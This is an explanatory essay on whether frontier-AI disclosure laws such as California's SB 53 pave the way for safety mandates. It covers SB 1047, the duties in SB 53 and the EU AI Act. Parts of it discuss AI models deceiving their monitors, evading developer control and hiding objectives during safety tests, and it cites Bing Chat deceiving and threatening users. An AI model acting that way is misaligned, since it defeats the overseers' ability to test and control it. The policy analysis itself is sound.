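# Do disclosure laws for frontier AI lead to laws that require developers to show their models are safe?

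## What disclosure laws and safety mandates ask of a developer

Frontier AI models are the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which was the first US state law aimed specifically at these models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, but not to show anyone that a model is safe enough to build or release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that SB 53 has since inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

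People who follow AI policy disagree about whether disclosure laws lead to stricter laws, hinder them, or make them unnecessary. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

### Which companies and which dangers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the act's obligations fall on large frontier developers.

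"Catastrophic risk" is narrower than the phrase suggests. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
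- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also leaves deepfakes, biased decisions and lost jobs to other laws.

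### Publishing, meeting a standard, showing safety

Suppose people worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Under a disclosure law, the developer must publish how it tests for that and what it found, and must not lie about either. The developer decides how thoroughly to test and what result would be bad enough to keep it from releasing the model.

Under a standard, someone other than the developer (a legislature, an agency or a standards body) decides what is adequate, and the state can punish a developer that falls short. The developer may still release a model first and be held accountable later.

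Under a safety mandate, a developer must show that its model meets the standard before training or releasing it.

A standard and a safety mandate differ in who bears the burden of proof. This hardly matters when the evidence is clear, since a plainly dangerous model fails either way, but it can decide the outcome when the evidence is thin, because the side with the burden loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. Evidence on some of the gravest dangers is thin. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, attributes experts' disagreement over rogue or deceptive AI partly to a small but growing body of evidence.

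A developer can present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts from a claim, for instance that this model, offered through a monitored online service, will not give a novice meaningful help with a pathogen. The developer then breaks the claim into smaller ones (the safeguards refuse such requests, they hold up under attack, the company would notice repeated attempts) and supports each with test results. A critic can then challenge a particular step in the argument instead of the conclusion as a whole.

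A developer may write a safety case under a disclosure law, but SB 53 does not require one and gives no official the power to reject one. The expert report behind SB 53 supported letting outsiders see into safety cases, to provide "clarity into how developers justify decisions around model safety", and the committee quoted that passage.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener wrote the stricter bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and later wrote SB 53. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

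Before training, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The bill would have forbidden release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Attorney General could have sued for damages and for an injunction, a court order that could have halted a release. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat,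 the Attorney General could also have sought penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, or 30 percent for repeat violations.

Even so, SB 1047 fell short of a safety mandate. It banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, but it had no approval step. The developer judged its own model and filed a signed statement of compliance up to 30 days after release, and an Attorney General who thought the risk unreasonable would have had to go to court. The blogger thezvi read the late text the same way in *Guide to SB 1047*, writing that the test was reasonable care, the default in common law, and that nobody had to "prove" anything.

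Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to its size threshold. Newsom (2024) wrote that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", while smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and he wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he remained open to binding rules. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

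SB 53 does little to address the objection about size. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test for the heavier duties. The bill Newsom vetoed and the bill he signed differ much more in what they require of the companies they cover.

On the day of the veto, Newsom also enlisted outside experts to advise the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the resulting working group. Its June 2025 report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Senator Scott Wiener then rebuilt SB 53 around the report (Wiener press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, July 2025).

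Legislators later cut the bill back further to meet opponents' concerns. According to the Assembly committee, they dropped a requirement for independent audits, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited several categories of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm. The committee called the approach "very light-touch". The changes did not win over most of the industry. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) listed OpenAI, Meta and Google among the companies that lobbied against the bill, and Anthropic as the only major developer openly in favour. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

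### The duties in SB 53

The act's main duties, in the order of the statute, are these. Cal OES is the California Office of Emergency Services.

| Duty | Who owes it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Always in force; review at least once a year | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones only | Before or at release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
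| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury | Cal OES; for the 24-hour notice, police or another suitable authority |
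| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers; anonymous internal channel at large ones only | Always in force | The Attorney General, federal authorities or company superiors |

The framework matters most. A large frontier developer must write it, publish it, put it into practice and comply with it. It has to describe the company's approach to ten matters, among them:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
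- the safeguards that follow from them;
- the use of outside assessors;
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model.

The act sets no threshold, and the committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. But the company must comply with the framework it writes, so the state can enforce what would otherwise be a voluntary promise. The company can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

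For most frontier developers, the transparency report lists basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses, and restrictions on use. Large developers also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A company may publish all this on release, so the act doesn't guarantee anyone time to read it beforehand. A model used only in-house needs no transparency report, though the confidential summaries to Cal OES partly fill that gap.

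Developers may not publish materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, though reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. They may redact trade secrets and material that bears on cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the nature of the redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

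A critical safety incident is one of four events:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

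Three of the four require that harm has already happened.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies, for example by excluding contractors. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The act shifts the burden of proof to developers only over how they treat staff, not over whether their models are safe. Once an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to an action such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken that action anyway.

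Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and apply only to large frontier developers. Only the Attorney General can sue for them. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

### One test result under different laws

Corvane, an invented company, has $2 billion in revenue and a new frontier model. In its published framework, it commits not to release a model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon unless the safeguards "substantially reduce" the risk. Three weeks before release, its testers find that the model can give such help and that 2 of their 50 attempts to get past the safeguards succeed.

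SB 53 does not require Corvane to report the result to the state. Nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived anyone, so the result is not a critical safety incident and neither reporting deadline applies. Corvane does have to follow its own framework, but the framework says "substantially reduce", which leaves room to conclude that 2 successful attacks in 50 is good enough. Releasing the model now would break the law if the company had promised that no attack would succeed in testing. Corvane could also loosen the commitment and publish its reasons within 30 days.

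On release day, Corvane must publish a summary of the assessment and its result, perhaps with redactions, and the summary must not mislead. A tester with reasonable cause to believe that the release poses a specific and substantial danger may report it to the Attorney General, who can pass the report on to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. The Attorney General can also sue for a penalty if Corvane has lied or failed to follow its framework. But SB 53 gives no official the power to block the release, so unless another law applies, only Corvane's managers can stop it.

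Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop it on the ground that an unreasonable risk remained. The office would first have had to learn of the result, most likely from an employee, or from a report the company had to file within 72 hours if the bypass counted as a critical failure of its controls.

Suppose a law requires that attempts to get past the safeguards succeed less than 5 percent of the time. Corvane's 2 in 50 is 4 percent, but 50 attempts is a small sample. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from about 0.5 to 14 percent, so the result cannot prove that Corvane is over the limit or under it. If the state has to prove that Corvane is over the limit, Corvane can release the model. Under a safety mandate, Corvane has to prove that it is under the limit, so it cannot release the model yet. To be 95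 percent confident of a rate below 5 percent, it would have to strengthen the safeguards and then run about 59 fresh attempts without a single success. It would put that result into a safety case, which a regulator or an approved outside body could accept or send back.

A mandate can delay a product that met the limit from the start, as it would if the true rate was always 1 percent. And 59 failed attacks prove little if the attackers were not very good, so the reviewing body needs people who can tell a strong test from a weak one. Such people are part of what writers on AI policy call state capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, money, legal powers and access that let a government judge safety claims.

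The debate includes three views of where SB 53 leads. The transition view is that disclosure laws prepare the way for a safety mandate by producing the evidence and public expertise it would need. The entrenchment view is that they block a mandate, because they settle the question with a weaker rule and remove the pressure to go further. The end-state view is that disclosure is enough and a mandate should not follow.

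## The argument that disclosure prepares the way for a safety mandate

According to the transition view, SB 53 is an early stage in a four-step process that ends with a safety mandate. First, developers' disclosures build up evidence about what frontier models can do and how well safeguards hold. Second, reports to officials add evidence that the public never sees. Third, the agencies that receive the reports hire technical staff and learn to judge safety claims. Fourth, companies get used to the work, so when a legislature proposes making them prove a model safe, they resist less than they did over SB 1047.

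The argument for gathering evidence first comes mostly from the experts who advised California after the SB 1047 veto, and the argument that weak rules can lead to strict ones comes mostly from research on climate policy.

### Why start with evidence

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) starts from a dilemma described in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but one that waits for strong evidence may have no time to act if capabilities jump suddenly.

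They respond that governments should accept other evidence besides observed harm. People know a nuclear weapon would do terrible damage without seeing one explode, and ExxonMobil's scientists forecast global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. They also say governments should pass laws that produce evidence by requiring disclosure, protecting outside researchers and whistleblowers, and creating a system for reporting harms.

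Bommasani and colleagues argue that transparency helps a government see whether it needs further measures "to lower risk to acceptable levels". They warn that transparency often doesn't secure accountability without outside checks, and they suggest that agencies could deal with some reported harms under existing laws. They take no position on any bill and don't predict what the evidence will show. The transition view adds to their argument the prediction that the evidence will favour a mandate.

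In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that governments can't simply wait for evidence before regulating AI. Developers hold much of that evidence and have little reason to share what embarrasses them. Lawmakers who won't act until the evidence is strong also delay the rules that would reveal it. And a technology's record can look good until the day it fails. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it broke apart during launch in 1986. They conclude that regulation should first aim to gather evidence, and they list 15 goals for doing so, on which Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US all had substantial room to do more.

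Casper and colleagues also criticise an earlier article on evidence-based AI policy, by Bommasani and colleagues, for setting milestones so vague that it is unclear what would count as meeting them. SB 53 has a similar weakness if it is meant as a first stage. The act sets no date or finding that would trigger the next stage, so a later legislature can always ask for another year of reports. The findings in the July 2025 draft, as printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, referred to future "additional legislation" only for smaller companies and models behind the frontier.

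### Disclosures build an evidence base

For this step to work, disclosures must tell outsiders something they didn't know, in enough detail to compare one company or model with another.

In one small example from before the law existed, company disclosures changed the draft within months. Bommasani and colleagues relied largely on what companies had published about their own models to show how much had changed since the veto. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then quoted the Google and OpenAI passages, noticed that both companies used capability thresholds,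 and got Senator Wiener to add thresholds to the bill.

Lawmakers borrowed only the practice of having thresholds, though, and let each company choose the level. The companies had also published all this voluntarily, so a disclosure law deserves credit for the evidence only if it brings out more. Developers did have more to disclose: in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, 14 large developers averaged 47 percent for openness about risks, 31 percent for safeguards and 15 percent for their models' effects once in use.

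This step in the argument would be weaker if the mandatory documents repeated the voluntary ones, if companies changed their tests so often that nobody could compare results, or if lawmakers drafting later bills did not use the documents. If the results were reassuring, disclosure would have produced the evidence base, but that evidence would be a reason to stop at disclosure.

### Reports carry the evidence to the state

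Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already have adverse event reporting, in which companies or users tell a public body about harms, malfunctions and sometimes near misses. The designer of such a system has to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who must file it and who can read it. These systems are useful for a new technology because officials can learn about dangers they didn't predict. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow list of events, reviewing the reports regularly and widening the list as officials learn more. They would require developers to report and let users do so voluntarily.

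SB 53 does start narrowly, since three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require that harm has already happened. Under the July 2025 amendments, as set out by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer would also have had to report the first time a model reached one of the company's own danger thresholds. The state could then have learned of a danger found in testing before it caused harm. The enacted list omits this requirement. The state's main regular source of unpublished information is now the confidential summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send to Cal OES.

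This step requires developers to notice and report incidents, and the information to get from Cal OES to lawmakers. The act has Cal OES send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year from 2027. A year with no reports might mean that the models were safe, that companies kept quiet, or that the definitions missed what went wrong. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions, and they think reporting works best where companies and regulators both want to find the problem. A developer whose model has deceived its monitors probably wants to fix the model, but may not want officials to know about it.

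The clearest evidence against this step would be a serious incident that the developer had not reported and that became public through journalists or a court case. Annual summaries with too little detail for a legislator to act on would also count against it.

### Agencies gain staff and skill

Economists and political scientists have studied how weak policies become strict ones, mostly in climate policy. In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017) describe a "ratcheting-up sequence", in which an early policy removes an obstacle to a stricter one by changing conditions such as institutions, politics or technology. The four kinds of obstacle they list are cost, groups with an interest in the status quo, weak institutions, and other jurisdictions that don't act. Weak institutions include agencies that lack the capacity to run a demanding rule, and they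 expect that governments will often have to build capacity first.

In AI, the argument goes, officials who spend a few years reading safety reports become able to run a mandate. This would happen only if the legislature paid for technical posts and officials learned the skills a mandate requires from the work, and neither is certain. Bommasani and colleagues note that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is estimated to need billions of dollars over ten years to administer and review mandatory cyber-incident reports, though they think the benefits probably far exceed the cost. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and set auditing standards, whereas SB 53 sends its reports to an emergency management office.

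Receiving a report is also easier than ruling on one. An official who has to accept or reject a safety case must find the weak step in the argument and defend the decision against a company's lawyers. SB 53 doesn't require any official to do this, and it gives Cal OES no power to demand the tests behind a summary. If the law defines incidents narrowly and nothing terrible happens, officials will also have very few incident reports to learn from.

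Evidence against this step would include state budgets with no new technical posts, and hearings on a stricter bill at which legislators still relied entirely on company staff and outside academics for expertise.

### Companies adapt and oppose the next law less

Climate policy is a well-studied example of one policy preparing the way for another. California and the EU supported clean energy technologies before they put a price on carbon. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization*, argue that this order helped politically because it lowered the cost of cutting emissions and built up interest groups in favour of cutting them. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) describes a "green spiral", the political scientist Nina Kelsey's term, in which clean energy companies grow, back more ambitious policy, and grow again because of it.

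Part of this applies to AI. A developer that already writes risk assessments needs less work to produce a safety case, so a mandate would cost it less. A company that already takes expensive precautions may also want its rivals to have to take them. Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that it would formalise what leading companies already did and that without it they might feel pressure to put growth ahead of safety (Albergotti, 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*). Because Anthropic said it already met the rule, its support doesn't show whether it would accept a limit that someone else had set.

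The analogy is weaker on interest groups. Subsidies create solar manufacturers, who earn more as climate policy tightens, but a disclosure law creates paperwork, and no one except perhaps law firms would profit from more of it. The companies that would gain from a safety mandate are auditors and testing firms. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have created work for them by requiring annual independent audits from 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the four-year delay as time for an auditing industry to develop, and called helping such a market grow a core function of government. Legislators removed the audit requirement, which was the part of the bill that most resembled the climate sequence.

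This step would look wrong if companies that complied with SB 53 cited their compliance as the reason to reject stricter rules, or if they lobbied as hard against the next bill as they did against SB 1047.

Some opponents of SB 53 warned of the same outcome that the transition view predicts. Albergotti wrote that AI companies opposed the bill because they saw it as the first step down a slippery slope. OpenAI told lawmakers that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA, the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, requires public bodies to study and publish the environmental effects of projects they carry out or approve. Its critics blame it for long lawsuits and a housing shortage. The comparison is imperfect because CEQA grew largely through private lawsuits, whereas only the Attorney General can sue over SB 53's disclosure duties.

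The forecast is weak evidence, since predicting the worst is a good way to defeat a bill, but it matters for how companies behave. A company that expects mild laws to lead to strict ones has reason to fight the mildest law as hard as the strictest, and to seek a federal law that blocks both.

### What a safety mandate needs

Even if all four steps work, a mandate needs certain things in place to operate. The table compares these with what SB 53 produces.

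| What a mandate needs | What SB 53 supplies | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on acceptable risk | Each large developer's own thresholds | A limit set by someone other than the developer |
| Tests that can support the claim | Summaries of assessments and results | Agreed methods, and any method for some of the gravest risks |
| A checker with access | A statement of how far outside evaluators took part | A right for any outsider to examine the model |
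| Officials able to judge | Incident reports and confidential summaries | Technical staff, and the full evidence behind the summaries |
| Power to refuse | Nothing; the Attorney General can only seek penalties | A statute that lets someone block or delay a release |

Published thresholds help a legislature set the limit. If five companies publish theirs, it can see what the industry regards as normal and ask why one company is more permissive than the rest. But choosing a limit is partly a judgement about values. If test results show that a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills 50 people, someone with public authority still has to decide whether that is too much.

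The tests are a harder problem. As the Corvane example showed, a developer can prove that its safeguards rarely fail by making enough well-designed attempts to get past them. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, agree that behavioural tests often suffice for such narrow claims. But they argue that these tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objectives, won't escape control, or has no catastrophic capability beyond a stated bound. For example, a model that hides an objective whenever it is tested would produce the same results as a model without one.

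Suppose an evaluator puts the chance that a model has a harmful hidden objective at 5 percent. If such a model would always behave well under test, 3,000 clean tests leave the estimate at 5 percent, because models with and without the objective would pass them all. If it instead had a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving in each test, independently of the others, the same 3,000 clean tests would lower the estimate to about 0.3 percent. The result therefore depends on how well a deceptive model could hide, which clean tests can't settle. The "cannot" in Seth and Sankarapu's title is right if the model could hide perfectly and too strong if it would sometimes misbehave under test, but a regulator wouldn't know which was the case.

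Tests that look inside a model may do better. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. The researchers needed access to the model's weights and internal activity, which outside evaluators don't normally get under current laws. Seth and Sankarapu also think this research is not yet mature enough to fill the gap alone. They propose adding it to the voluntary arrangements under which some outside groups already test models before release.

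In their comparison of seven laws and codes, Seth and Sankarapu rate SB 53 worst for the gap between the claims it covers and what outsiders can check. The rating is somewhat harsh, since the law only requires companies to describe how they assess such risks. The gap is a more serious problem for a mandate, which would require companies to prove the claims. More disclosure of the same kind wouldn't help, because even thousands of published test results wouldn't be the right kind of evidence. A legislature could limit the mandate to claims that tests can support, such as how well safeguards resist attack, and require precautions like monitoring and restricted permissions where tests can't support the claims.

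Disclosure doesn't lead to the third item, access for a checker, either. SB 53 requires companies to describe their use of outside assessors but doesn't require them to use any. Bommasani and colleagues report that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so researchers who test a model without permission risk a ban or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work. The audits that legislators dropped from SB 53 would have given auditors a company's safety records, but only to check whether it had followed its own plan.

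Only a new statute can give officials the power to refuse approval of a model, even if they have reviewed disclosure reports for years. Evidence from those reports may persuade a legislature to pass one.

### Evidence that the developer chose

Another objection to the transition view is that a standard built on evidence from disclosure laws will tend to suit developers, who pick the tests, write the summaries and decide what to redact.

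Casper and colleagues give an example of what companies leave out when they can. After Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, users found that it sometimes deceived and threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the choices that had led to them. Casper and colleagues also argue that researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure, and they cite a review finding that many tests of whether AI systems are harmless mostly measure how capable they are. If a legislature based a standard on the available tests, the standard would have the same faults.

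I think the best reply is that biased evidence is still useful for some purposes. A company's statement that its model is close to helping novices with biological weapons is more believable than a statement that the model is safe, because the company usually has more to lose by making it. The company may also gain from looking powerful, so officials should check even this claim. Published methods also let other researchers repeat a test or explain what is wrong with it, and differences between companies' reports raise questions that a single report wouldn't. A legislature can use this evidence to decide whether it needs a standard and which dangers the standard should cover, then have an independent body set the limit and run the tests.

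The reply doesn't show that disclosure can prove a particular model meets the standard, because that requires someone other than the developer to check. Bommasani and colleagues accept this. They recommend outside evaluation as well as publication because developers can't fully understand the risks of their own models, and outside evaluators are more numerous, varied and independent. SB 53 followed their advice on publication, incident reports and whistleblowers but did much less about outside evaluation, so the reply is a stronger defence of the law they recommended than of the one California passed.

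### Whether disclosure has to come first

People who hold the transition view may be making the strong claim that a state can't write or administer stricter rules without first having a disclosure law, or the weak claim that having one helps.

The EU is a good test of the strong claim. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". By default, these include models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires the providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties took effect in August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them, including by requiring a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to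 show that they comply. A provider that signs its safety chapter agrees to set tiers of risk, to go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable, and to explain that judgement in a report to the Commission's AI Office.

The EU imposed duties to publish and to reduce risk in the same law, with no earlier stage in which developers only had to disclose, so the strong claim is false as a general rule.

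The EU example is limited because the EU's rules, though stricter than SB 53, are not a full safety mandate. A provider chooses its own tiers and doesn't need approval before it releases a model, so someone could still hold that disclosure must come before an approval requirement. Companies had also begun to publish safety frameworks before the Code existed, some under commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and the Code's signatories commit to producing much the same kind of document. That supports the view that evidence helps, though in this case companies produced it without a disclosure law. The EU also has less to lose than California if developers object, since most of the largest ones are American.

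California's history also counts against the strong claim. Both houses of its legislature passed SB 1047 before any law like SB 53 existed, and the bill failed because Governor Newsom vetoed it. Newsom did ask for rules based on evidence, but he objected mainly to the bill's size threshold, and more disclosure would not have answered that objection.

By skipping the disclosure stage, the EU may have imposed duties before anyone has good ways to verify that companies meet them. Seth and Sankarapu judge that outsiders can check only part of what Article 55 covers, and Casper and colleagues include the EU among the places that could do much more to seek evidence. Both points fit the weak claim, since better evidence would make the EU's rules work better.

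The weak claim is plausible but hard to test. Pahle and colleagues say that anyone who claims a sequence must show that an obstacle existed, how the earlier policy helped to remove it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. They admit that this is very hard to do. If California passed a safety mandate in 2029, that alone wouldn't show that SB 53 had prepared the way, because the mandate might equally have followed from a disaster or a change of governor. Supporters of the transition view would need to point to particular disclosures that lawmakers relied on, officials whose experience with the reports made the new law workable, or companies that dropped their opposition after complying with the disclosure law.

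## The arguments that disclosure will last, as a failure or as the right result

SB 53 may lead to nothing stricter. People who hold the entrenchment view expect this and partly blame the law for it, because they think a weak rule changes what voters, companies, courts and other legislatures do next. People who hold the end-state view would be content with that outcome.

### Voters may think someone has dealt with the problem

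Legislators are more likely to act on a danger when voters worry about it. A law about catastrophic risk may calm voters without making anyone safer, and anyone who proposes a second law then has to explain why the first was not enough.

*California's Disclosure Gambit*, a January 2026 essay from Stanford Law School, makes this complaint most sharply. SB 53 makes companies describe their precautions against a risk the law itself calls catastrophic, but it doesn't make them prove that the precautions work. The essay contrasts this with nuclear power, where regulators rely on inspections, verification and continuous monitoring. It argues that a law like SB 53 would not have prevented Chernobyl but would have created "an appearance of regulatory oversight".

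One reply is that "catastrophic" describes how bad an event would be, not how likely it is, and a legislature that doesn't know the likelihood can reasonably begin with a light rule. The essayist accepts a light rule as a start but objects to relying on information alone, arguing that disclosure disciplines companies only when a performance standard and an enforcer turn the information into limits on what companies may do.

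Some of the essay's supporting material is weaker. It gives SB 53 an average score of 1.75 out of 5 on four of 37 principles for responsible AI, and the lowest of the four scores is for the handling of training data, which the law was not meant to address. It also overstates the contrast with SB 1047 by describing that bill as a ban on releasing models that failed defined safety tests. SB 1047 defined no such tests and left developers to judge their own models first. A companion table, Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, has a more useful list of what legislators gave up after the veto: a ban on some releases, mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board.

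The critics cite no polling on whether SB 53 reassured anyone. Governor Newsom himself said that the bill "does a little, not enough". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the remark in arguing against a federal version of the law.

Concern among policymakers seems to have risen after the law took effect. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) recalls someone from the national security world telling him that "no one cared about AI until Mythos". The model apparently did more to raise concern than the disclosure law had in its first three months. A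 false sense of security could still do harm between such events, when few people are paying attention.

### Companies may defend a rule they already meet

Much of SB 53 codifies practices that the largest developers already claimed to follow, as Brookings notes in *What is California's AI safety law?* In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic praised the law for letting developers keep flexibility in how they implement their safety measures.

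The Stanford essayist attributes the choice of disclosure partly to the power of AI companies. Writing reports takes money and executives' time, but it doesn't threaten the business the way a release ban or a performance standard would. On this reasoning, once the law exists, a company has already paid to comply and can point to its compliance whenever someone demands more, so keeping the law as it is becomes its cheapest option.

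OpenAI's conduct fits this account. The company criticised SB 53 as a bill, but Brookings writes that it has not opposed the enacted law, though it has stressed that federal law should override separate state rules. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, after the legislatures of New York and Illinois had passed similar bills, OpenAI endorsed the shared framework as the foundation for a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". But the endorsement fits the transition view just as well, since on that view companies get used to a rule and stop fighting it. The Illinois law also requires independent audits, so OpenAI doesn't seem to be defending disclosure alone. Its response to a bill with a limit it had not chosen would be a better test.

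Anthropic is a clearer counterexample. It supported all three state laws, and then in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

### The companies' own documents may become the standard

American courts decide many injury cases by asking whether the defendant took reasonable care, and they treat what others in the industry do as evidence of what that requires. Published safety frameworks supply that evidence. Dean Ball, a policy writer who was later the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, saw this as a merit of SB 1047. After the bill was vetoed, he said on a Lawfare podcast that publishing safety plans was a good idea in general and helped clarify what the bill's reasonable care standard would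 mean.

But companies write the frameworks, and SB 53 sets no minimum for the precautions in them. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that a developer could in effect publish that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. If five developers all publish modest precautions, a sixth that matches them looks careful. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, and precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones.

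Courts can hold a company liable even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios, which would have warned them of a storm, although tugs did not generally carry them. The judges could see that a radio was cheap and available. In an AI case, someone would need to show the judge that a better safeguard existed, and most people who know that work for developers.

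The Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 has the same problem. It requires outside auditors to check the leading developers every year. The auditors confirm that each company complies with its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). These audits go beyond what California requires, but each company still decides how safe its models must be.

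### Other legislatures may copy the weak rule

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. But according to MultiState, the law New York ended up with has nearly the same definitions, duties and enforcement as California's. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reported similar bills in Michigan, Massachusetts and Illinois.

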